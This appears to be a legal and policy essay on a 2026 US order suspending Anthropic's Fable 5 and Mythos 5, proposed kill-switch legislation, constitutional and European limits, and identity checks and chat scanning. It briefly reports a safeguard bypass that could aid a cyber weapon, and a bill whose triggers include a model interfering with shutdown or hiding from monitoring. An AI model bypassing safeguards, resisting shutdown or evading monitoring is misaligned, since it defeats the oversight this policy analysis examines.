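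The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

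On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only orally. The requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

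On 23 June an American customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform".

On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had stronger safeguards. Commerce could list the few organisations that used Mythos 5, but it had no such list for Fable 5, which was aimed at the general public.

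Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to DW, the company agreed in return to look for security risks and address them. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models and to disclose malicious activity involving either of these two models. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

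In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also commits to giving government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, promptly telling officials about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and supplying staff and computing power for joint research. It trained a new filter that stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

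The ban therefore led to new monitoring of both the developer and its users that no legislature had voted on. Anthropic presents the commitments as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, and it may well have wanted some of them. But it was not bargaining freely, because it could lose its main product again on the same evening it received a letter.

The ban probably did not prevent much harm. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight reproduced the exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used another model. The government's best defence is that officials could not know within three days how far the bypass would go. That may justify a short pause, but it is a poor reason for an order without an end date.

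### Was access to the models an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A Commerce regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

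In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but the letter applied to every foreigner in the world. A nurse in Canada lost access because of a rule about Russian and Chinese spies, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the rule so broadly.

Both grounds also require an export or a similar transfer. When someone in Toronto asks a question of a model on an American server, the question and the answer cross the border but the model stays on the server. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce told companies that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology.

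American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the rule fits chatbots badly, because the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Someone who receives only Fable 5's answers has even less to work with than an engineer who has object code.

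Commerce could reply that rivals can train their own models on those answers, a practice called distillation. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail, because the possibility of slow, difficult extraction from object code did not make sharing it a controlled release. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that a sufficiently dangerous answer might itself be controlled technology, since export rules cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as hacking tools. That would support a ban on certain answers, but to justify cutting foreigners off from everything else the model does, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest.

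Commerce has a stronger case for controlling the model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the technology itself. This control would affect foreign engineers at Anthropic but not ordinary users, who query the model without ever receiving its weights.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The law firm Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that the Commerce Department does not yet have this power. But legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about existing powers, so the department's three opinions are better evidence of whether it has this one.

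The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. A hosted model has one, as Anthropic showed when it cut off access worldwide in a few hours. The objection is much stronger for models that people have already downloaded.

### What a private letter leaves out

The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters telling them they need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters have usually named particular buyers, such as Chinese chip companies with possible links to weapons programmes, and have often preceded a public rule. A letter takes effect at once, which matters if attackers are already using a bypass.

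Before a public rule takes effect, an agency normally publishes a draft, takes comments and explains its final decision. The rule then applies to every company in the same position. None of this happened in June, and competitors could not tell which capability had triggered the letter or whether their own models had it.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two standards officials might have been using. The narrower standard lets them control a model only if it gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere, while the broader one covers any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong defence under the narrower standard but irrelevant under the broader one. Hoefer sees a real argument for the broader standard, because a government that waits for proof may act only after a capability has spread.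 But almost every frontier model has some sensitive capability, so this standard would leave officials free to choose which company to stop.

That freedom is a particular problem here because of the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic. In February and March 2026, the administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal court in California called the government's record for those decisions "slim". Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly did not plan similar export controls for other models with the same level of ability. This does not prove that the June letter was retaliation, but a published standard would have made the suspicion easier to test.

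The letter would do badly under the human rights test of legality, because nobody could have read the rule beforehand and it gave officials almost unlimited discretion. American export law is less strict. It exempts most export decisions from the usual duties to give notice and invite comments, and from the main statute on judicial review. The section that Lutnick cited lists private letters as one form of interim control, but it applies to technology that the government has identified through a process that includes public comment. A court would therefore want to know whether Commerce had ever identified hosted AI models through that process.

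The Constitution may require more. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) concerned a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company sell its wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. On that reasoning, Anthropic had a fair claim to a written account of at least the unclassified evidence.

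Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead issue a public rule that identifies the technical features of concern and adds models with those features to a temporary category on its control list. Commerce could still send a letter for the first few days of an emergency, provided the letter soon expired or was replaced by the rule.

#### The June 2 executive order

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that seemed to rule out licensing. In May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the administration had been considering requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models, which one senior official compared to the approval of new drugs. Trump's order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead set up a voluntary process. The National Security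 Agency would decide which models have advanced hacking abilities, and developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new AI models. A later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the Commerce letter did not breach the order. A developer who had read 3(c) as a promise that the government would not require licences was mistaken.

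The letter may also have made developers feel less free to refuse requests under the voluntary process. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off, another developer announced that it would first release its new models to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. It is hard to know whether the company would have agreed a month earlier.

### Two proposals for stopping a model

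The FRONTIER Act would replace such letters with a defined procedure. The July text in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which would leave the secretary to decide how near the danger must be. An order could apply to the whole model or only to certain users, uses or means of access, so it could be much milder than the June shutdown.

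The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would last up to 45 days and need only a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the secretary would have to give the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The company could then request a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. To continue, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings, which would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings.

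The bill's main weakness is that no court could review the evidence until there was a final order. Before then, a company could go to court only to argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. A provisional order can last 45 days, and Anthropic's models were unavailable for less than half that time. If officials had used this procedure in June, the episode could have ended before a judge saw the evidence.

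Anthropic's main defence might not have worked under the bill either. Help with a cyber weapon creates a catastrophic risk only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic could have argued that the other models offered the same help. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can find the information somewhere other than an AI model. Officials could infer that a model can still create a catastrophic risk when other models offer the same help.

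The bill would also ban federal officials from stopping a model in any other way because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would not necessarily have blocked the June letter, which was based on the risk that foreign intelligence services would get the models. A future administration could present the same worry as an export law issue and avoid the hearing. Congress could prevent that by applying the procedure to any order that stops a frontier model on national security grounds. It still has time to do so, since Trahan published only a summary of a rewritten bill in November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

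The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is mainly about models that act against their developers' wishes. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July, days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that each took more than $100 million in computing power to train. These companies would have to be able to cut off a user, stop a model from answering or shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules, and would have to consider milder steps too, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or switching customers to an earlier version.

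The department could order these steps only after an incident. The qualifying incidents are interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A model that helped a terrorist grow a pathogen might cause no qualifying incident until people had died. Orders under the bill would therefore usually come too late to prevent catastrophic misuse.

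The bill's powers over users are broader than its name suggests. A company would have to be able to suspend any account that the department identifies as posing a risk of an incident, a crime or a breach of the company's terms of service. After an incident, the department could order such suspensions if they were proportionate, but the bill gives suspended users no way to appeal.

| | June 2026 letter | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act |
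|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary |
| What triggers an order | Emerging technology, and risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk | A listed incident that has already occurred |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None |
| Review | Narrow, because export law limits lawsuits | Hearing, then a court after a final order | Reconsideration within five days, and a federal appeals court |
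| Maximum civil penalty for defying the order | About $300,000 before inflation, or twice the value of the transaction | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

Orders under the Kill Switch Act should expire, as they do under the FRONTIER Act, and the FRONTIER Act should let a company ask an appeals court for review straight away, as the Kill Switch Act does.

### Where the power must come from

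In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do so. In a separate opinion that courts still use as a guide, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. If Congress has said nothing, whether the president can act may depend on the circumstances.

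A president cannot create a licensing system for AI just by declaring it dangerous. A 2024 memorandum by the Institute for Law and AI, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, surveys the laws a president might use without new legislation, including the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law. Congress wrote none of these as a permit system for AI, and each leaves large gaps. For example, funding conditions bind only companies that take the money, and export controls largely do not cover an American who uses an American model in the United States.

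The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate scarce materials and give government orders priority. Using it to stop a company from selling a product would stretch it further than the 2023 reporting order did. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Courts have not decided whether an AI data centre is such a facility, and few threats of misuse would involve a war.

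The International Emergency Economic Powers Act looks more promising. Once a president has declared an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad, the Act allows the government to block or prohibit many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not allow tariffs. The Act gives the president power to "regulate" imports, but the majority held that this does not include a power to tax.

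A ban on foreign access to a model is easier to defend than a tariff, because the Act expressly mentions prohibiting transactions. But the president cannot use the Act to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films, and Legion LegalTech argues that Fable 5 and its answers belong in the same category. The Act would also be a weak basis for shutting a model down for Americans when the feared attacker is American.

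The tariff case also matters for the major questions doctrine, which demands clear permission from Congress and which courts might have applied to the 2023 reporting order. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of the Act was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, has argued that the doctrine should not apply to national security and foreign policy. The Court has not decided whether it applies to security measures such as export controls.

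If the doctrine does apply, the June letter is hard to defend, because a power to withdraw general-purpose software from people all over the world is clearly significant and Congress did not mention AI models in the export statute. Even if the doctrine does not apply, Commerce still has to explain how using a model counts as an export. A new statute would solve both problems, which is a better reason for passing one than any weakness in existing safety rules.

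### When a permit becomes censorship

Even Congress must comply with the First Amendment, which sets especially strict limits on prior restraints. These are government bans or permit requirements that apply before publication. They do more damage than later punishment because the public never gets to judge the material.

In the leading case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Nixon administration could not stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart, whose reasoning was among the narrowest in the majority, believed that some of the disclosures would harm the country, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A forecast that an AI paper might one day help a terrorist would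 fall far short of that standard.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The judge ruled this way partly because Congress had passed a law restricting nuclear weapons data and partly because wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. About six months later, a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case. The ruling is the best precedent for restricting a publication that would help people build weapons of mass destruction, but it is weak because it came from a single trial judge and no higher court reviewed it.

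Where a permit system for speech is allowed at all, it needs fast procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state censor who wants to ban a film must go to court promptly and prove the case there, and that any restraint before the court decides must be brief. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company has to sue instead, and it may have to wait weeks before it can. This arrangement is lawful if a shutdown order regulates a dangerous product, but probably not if it restrains speech.

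Judges have faced that question with software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program in the 1990s, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 two of three appeals judges sided with him in *Bernstein v. United States*. They reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and objected that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadlines and didn't provide for judicial review. The appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the ruling. The government relaxed its rules before the court could rule again, so later courts can find *Bernstein* persuasive but don't have to follow it.

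### Licensing models and classifying research

Mark and Scher argued in 2025 that the government would find it easier to defend licensing AI models than classifying AI research. The precedents mostly support them. A research paper explains ideas to other people, and the Pentagon Papers case makes it very difficult for the government to ban its publication. The government can currently classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. The main exception is the law on nuclear weapons data, which can restrict what private citizens work out for themselves, and Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI. Unlike a paper, a model can also search a network for weaknesses and break in, and a state that regulates that ability is not obviously regulating an opinion.

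The argument works best for a hosted model. Suppose a law required a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to pass a security test before a company could serve it. The test would concern what the system can do, and the company could still publish whatever it liked about the model. Courts would probably treat this much like safety approval for other products, and the *Freedman* rules might not apply. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not ready to accept that a chatbot's answers are speech, though that was an early ruling and other courts may disagree.

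Publishing a model's weights is harder to classify. Like Bernstein, a developer who posts weights puts a file online for others to study and change. But weights are billions of numbers that people can't read the way they read source code, so a judge might see them as closer to a machine than to a text. The government's interest is also stronger, because nobody can recall the file. A licence for releasing weights could survive if it depended on specific tests and came with short deadlines and quick access to a judge. Without those safeguards, it would have the defects the judges found in *Bernstein*.

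What a licensing test measures also matters, as it does for reporting duties. Officials who could refuse a licence because a model gave "biased" answers would be controlling which opinions a model may express, whereas testing whether it helps novices make nerve agents measures a dangerous ability.

Supporters of classification can fairly object that licensing, though easier to defend in court, may not stop the threat. Licensing does not restrict research, so a published method that makes training much cheaper could let unlicensed groups build what only a licensed company could build before. In an extreme case, the answer is probably a narrow ban, similar to the one in *Progressive*, on publishing details that would directly help someone make a weapon. Such a ban would not cover a general paper on how to train models more efficiently.

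### Business and property rights in Europe

European law gives companies more explicit economic rights than the US Constitution but makes those rights easier to restrict. Article 16 of the EU Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the EU Court of Justice upheld a rule that made a broadcaster with exclusive football rights let other channels show short extracts for almost nothing. The court said governments may limit this freedom in many ways in the public interest. Requiring a safety licence for frontier models would be well within what the court allows if the licence conditions were clear and proportionate.

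The EU has no licensing system for AI models, but under the AI Act the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where necessary, and may fine a provider that refuses. The provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, which would ask whether a milder step, such as blocking one capability, would have been enough.

The European Convention also protects possessions, which can include a licence that a business depends on. In *Megadat.com v. Moldova* (2008), a regulator cancelled the licences of the country's largest internet provider because it had not reported a change of address. Other companies that had made similar mistakes kept their licences. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, citing the drastic penalty for a minor fault, the unequal treatment and the lack of a proper chance to object. A European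 government that stopped one developer's model over a weakness it tolerated in others would face the same criticisms.

Users who lose access can also bring a claim. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court wanted to block one website that insulted the country's founder. The telecoms authority said the only technical way to do this was to block all of Google Sites, and the resulting block cut off an unrelated academic's page. The European Court of Human Rights held that this violated his freedom of expression, partly because the Turkish court had not considered a narrower measure or the effect on other users. A European order aimed at some users that forced a company to cut off all of them would raise the same problem. Europeans who lost access to Fable 5 in June could not use this argument, because the European Convention on Human Rights does not bind the United States.

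## Identity checks on people who use AI

Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 in June because it could not tell which were foreigners. A company that knows who its customers are can block a few and keep serving the rest, so an identity check can be less restrictive than a ban. But it ends anonymous use for everyone who has to pass it. A legal duty to run these know-your-customer checks is easier to justify for a few dangerous tools than for ordinary chatbot accounts.

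### Checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies rent out servers and often don't know what their customers run on them. Identity checks by these companies could reach people who train their own models or run downloaded ones on rented servers, whom checks by chatbot companies would miss.

The US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The department argued that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack, and move to new servers before anyone can trace them. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer might be training a large model useful for cyberattacks. Providers with good programmes against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

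The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, as reproduced in AGORA, would have required cloud providers to record each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and phone number, plus the time and IP address of each login. Providers would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

*Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, a summary of objections by the digital rights group CDT, points out that Americans would have had to prove they were American. CDT also argued that the reports on AI training would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which bars providers from giving the government customer details without a subpoena or similar legal process. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought good security practices would work better than identity checks.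 If that is right, the checks would fail the necessity test, though the proposed exemption partly addresses this objection.

The consultation closed in April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists the proposal as under consideration. The department could try to revive the identity checks separately from the reports on AI training, because the checks were based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, while the reports were based on the Biden order that he revoked.

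In the meantime, the department has added customer checks to its rules on chip exports. To get approval to sell certain chips to China under the relaxed policy in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company must certify that the buyer will screen people who use the chips remotely. The company must also give the US government a list of remote users with links to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

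A broader rule followed in November 2026, requiring suppliers of advanced chips to find out whether a foreign data centre serves companies based in China or other restricted countries. Suppliers need a licence if the data centre gives those companies more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips provide. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knew a licence was necessary, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that the department has the authority for the whole rule, since it used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. Because the rule concerns large corporate customers, it has little effect on individuals' privacy, but it would also miss a terrorist who rents one server.

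### Checks by AI developers

Developers already check some business customers voluntarily. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a representative's government ID before giving them access to some advanced models through its programming interface. Anthropic asks for an organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and one person's photo ID, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Much of the company information is already in public registers, so the check reveals little. Asking what a customer plans to do with the model is more intrusive.

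Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask some users for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said this applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal. Anthropic's help page also mentions checks for access to "certain capabilities" and as part of routine integrity checks, so the company could extend them without changing much of what it tells users.

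Persona, a contractor, holds the documents and selfies, but Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal. Both companies may have to disclose them under valid legal process. No statute requires these checks, so a user cannot easily challenge them as unconstitutional. If Congress made them compulsory, the law on anonymity would apply.

### The right to be anonymous

In his 2015 report on encryption and anonymity, UN Special Rapporteur David Kaye recommended that states not make identification "a condition for access to digital communications and online services". He considered blanket bans on anonymity unnecessary and disproportionate. His recommendation does not bind states, but its wording is broad enough to cover chatbots. The Global Network Initiative now recommends that governments let people use AI in ways that protect their identity.

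American law protects anonymous speech more firmly. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required such leaflets to name their author, and its elections commission fined her $100. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in her favor. The majority said anonymity protects people with unpopular opinions, and noted that Ohio had other laws against false statements. It added that a state might be able to justify a narrower identification rule.

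McIntyre would have had to reveal her name to every reader, whereas a chatbot user reveals it only to a company. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is a closer comparison because the people affected had to identify themselves only to the Post Office. It held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it, and the US Supreme Court struck down the requirement because people would hesitate to ask officials for such material. People who had to show a passport before asking a chatbot about communism or abortion might also hesitate, particularly if they thought officials could see the records.

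The Court has since accepted some identity checks online. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults. The majority reasoned that the state may keep this material from children and that checking age is an ordinary way to do so. A government could make a similar argument for identity checks on a tool that designs viruses, because it may keep such a tool from people with no legitimate use for it. The argument doesn't extend to a chatbot that people mostly use for homework and recipes.

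### Breyer and the register of phone users

European governments have a better precedent in the European Court of Human Rights' *Breyer v. Germany* (2020). German law made phone companies record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card. Patrick and Jonas Breyer, two civil liberties campaigners, complained that this treated every phone user as a potential suspect. The court ruled against them by six votes to one.

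The full judgment, published by the legal database BAILII, depends on how little the companies had to record. The register showed who owned a number but not whom they called, what they said or where they were, so the judges considered the interference "of a rather limited nature". They accepted that registration makes investigations much faster. The Breyers objected that criminals could give false names or use foreign SIM cards, but the court replied that a rule can be useful even if some people evade it. Only 15 of the 34 European states surveyed required companies to store such data. The court took this to mean that Europe had no common view, which gave Germany more latitude.

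Germany also limited what officials could do with the register. An authority needed a separate legal basis for each request and had to delete any data it did not need. Independent data protection authorities could inspect a log of the searches, and companies deleted a customer's details at the end of the year after the contract ended. Police did not need a judge's permission, and the court held that review was important but not decisive for such limited data.

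Judge Ranzoni dissented. He thought the majority had missed the purpose of the register, which was to link people to phone numbers and therefore to everything investigators might learn about their calls. He also objected that the register covered the whole population and was open to many authorities, including customs officers looking for undeclared work. The Breyers cited official figures showing that automated searches covered 34.8 million sets of data in 2015, up from 26.6 million in 2008. ARTICLE 19, a free speech organisation that intervened in the case, called the judgment a blow to anonymous communication. Vermeulen (2020), a researcher at Ghent University, thought the court had reached the right result.

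*Breyer* would probably allow a bare list of chatbot customers. But the German register contained nothing that people had said on the phone, while a chatbot company usually stores its customers' conversations. If the company also holds their names, one request can connect the two, and Ranzoni's objection becomes much stronger. He relied on *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), in which the Strasbourg court treated the name behind an internet address as inseparable from the online activity it exposed. The judges in *Breyer* examined only the right to privacy and left open whether freedom of expression includes a right to anonymity.

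### Are AI companies like banks?

Banks are the usual model for know-your-customer duties. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required American banks to keep records of their customers' transactions and report large cash transactions, which the Treasury defined as those over $10,000. A 2001 law also required banks to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 by six votes to three. It held that making a bank keep records was not a search, because the government could see them only through existing legal process. Banks also had to send some reports straight to the government, but these covered large cash transactions, which criminals often use. The American Civil Liberties Union claimed that its bank records would expose its supporters, but the Court found the claim premature. Justice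 Powell, who voted with the majority, warned that a significant extension of the reporting duty would raise serious constitutional questions, since people's finances can reveal their activities, associations and beliefs.

By this reasoning, Congress could probably make AI companies record who their customers are. Requiring them to report what customers ask would be much closer to what worried Powell, because conversations reveal beliefs more directly than cash deposits do.

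The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that bank-style rules make even less sense for AI. A bank can recognise a cash deposit of more than $10,000 without knowing why the customer made it. No similar threshold separates dangerous cybersecurity questions from routine ones, so a developer that feared penalties would report every doubtful case. Cato gives the example of a tester protecting a rural hospital and a ransomware gang member who both ask a model to map a network's exposed services.

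That example partly supports identity checks, since the two differ only in who they are. Cato replies that only honest customers would tell the truth. A passport is harder to fake than a job description, but gangs can buy stolen identities, spread their work over several accounts, or run an open model themselves. The *Breyer* court was not very concerned about evasion, but it was considering ordinary crime, where catching careless offenders is useful. Catastrophic misuse is likely to involve a few determined people, so a check that stops only the careless would achieve less.

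Cato also doubts that the banking rules work. It cites a year in which they cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, or about one for every 100,000 reports. These figures understate the rules' value, because other agencies also use the reports and some criminals avoid banks for fear of being reported. Cato's security objection is harder to answer. If AI companies had to record what thousands of customers were testing, attackers who obtained the files could learn which systems had weaknesses. Security researchers might also stop asking useful questions.

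Most of these problems are smaller if the check covers only the most dangerous capabilities. Cato itself accepts checks when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. With such a limited check, the company can draw a clear line based on which tool a customer wants, without having to interpret each question. It can also verify a few hundred laboratories more carefully than 700 million people.

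Even limited checks might deny access to an independent researcher without a laboratory, and they do little to stop a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. He would have passed almost any identity check, though a record of his access might have helped investigators find him sooner.

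### Real-name rules in China

China requires the identity checks that Kaye advised against. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, makes companies verify users' real identities before letting them post or send messages online. Rules from January 2023 extend this requirement to services that generate text, images and other content with AI. These services usually verify identity through a phone number, which people can get only by showing ID. Companies must also assist the police and security services.

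The companies collect information similar to that in the German register. The main difference is that Chinese users have no independent court or regulator that can reliably stop the police from using it. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) finds that China's AI laws give users reasonable rights against companies but place no restriction on the state. It describes social media complaints from people who had a police visit after buying something suspicious, such as a camera drone. These are anecdotes about purchases rather than chatbots, but attaching a name to every AI account would make such visits easier. The article also describes a huge 2025 leak of names, ID numbers and passwords, a danger that would remain even with good courts.

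### What makes a check easier to justify

The scope of an ID requirement matters most. If a law requires ID only for a specific capability, such as designing viruses, it affects few people and gives them a reason for the check. To require ID for every account, a government needs evidence that anonymous users pose a serious danger and that narrower checks would miss it.

The less data a company keeps, the less a thief or a future government can take. The company that verifies a passport could tell the developer only that the customer passed, then delete the scan. But if nobody keeps the name, investigators cannot trace an attacker afterwards. A reasonable compromise is for the verifier to keep the name and the developer to keep any conversations under a random number, so that neither alone can connect the name to the conversations. Anthropic's arrangement with Persona lacks this separation,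 since Anthropic can open the identity records itself.

Officials should have to make a request about a particular person to see identity records, and should need a judge's approval if the name would lead them to that person's conversations. Automated searches like Germany's would be hard to defend for a register of AI users. Requiring companies to send every customer's details to the government in advance would be even harder to defend, because officials would hold the whole list before they suspected anyone.

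Users also need a way to appeal, because checks fail for innocent reasons such as a blurred photograph or an expired passport. Anthropic lets people retry the check and contest a ban, but its own staff decide the outcome. If the state made the check compulsory, a regulator or court should be able to overrule the company, and users should keep access to the ordinary chatbot while they wait for a decision on access to the dangerous tool.

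## Scanning and storing users' conversations

Identity checks don't show which customers are planning an attack. To find those customers, a person or a program has to examine what people type. Europe's two top courts have ruled repeatedly on government searches of phone calls, emails and internet records, but neither has ruled on a law that requires AI companies to scan chats. Their judgments leave some room for temporary scanning aimed at weapons of mass destruction, but almost none for storing everyone's conversations in case the police want them later.

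### From classifier to police file

Monitoring a conversation can involve four steps. Software called a classifier scores each request or answer. An employee reads the conversations with high scores. The company stores some or all of the text, and officials obtain some of the stored text.

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered surveillance that went through similar stages. Intelligence agencies collected messages in bulk, applied search terms, had analysts read the matches, and then kept or shared the results. Britain argued that the agencies meaningfully interfered with privacy only when they selected messages for examination. The court held instead that the right to privacy applies at every stage and that the interference grows as the process continues. It did not consider the interference particularly significant when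 an agency collected messages and immediately discarded some of them. Under that approach, having a classifier score a chat without keeping a record intrudes on privacy much less than having an employee read it.

AI companies often store conversations before anyone reviews them, because users want to return to old chats. They may also keep what they have inferred about a user, according to a discussion among technology and human rights experts reported in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026). AI agents that people connect to their email or browser can also access private messages, screenshots and passwords. What a government can obtain depends on whether the company kept this material and can link it to a user.

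When a company chooses to run a classifier, it is moderating its own service, and the state interferes only if it demands the results. If a law requires any of the four steps, that step is itself a state interference. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for a private company's storage of the applicant's data because Russian law required it, even though there was no evidence that officials had looked at the data. By that reasoning, the state interferes as soon as a legally required classifier scores a conversation.

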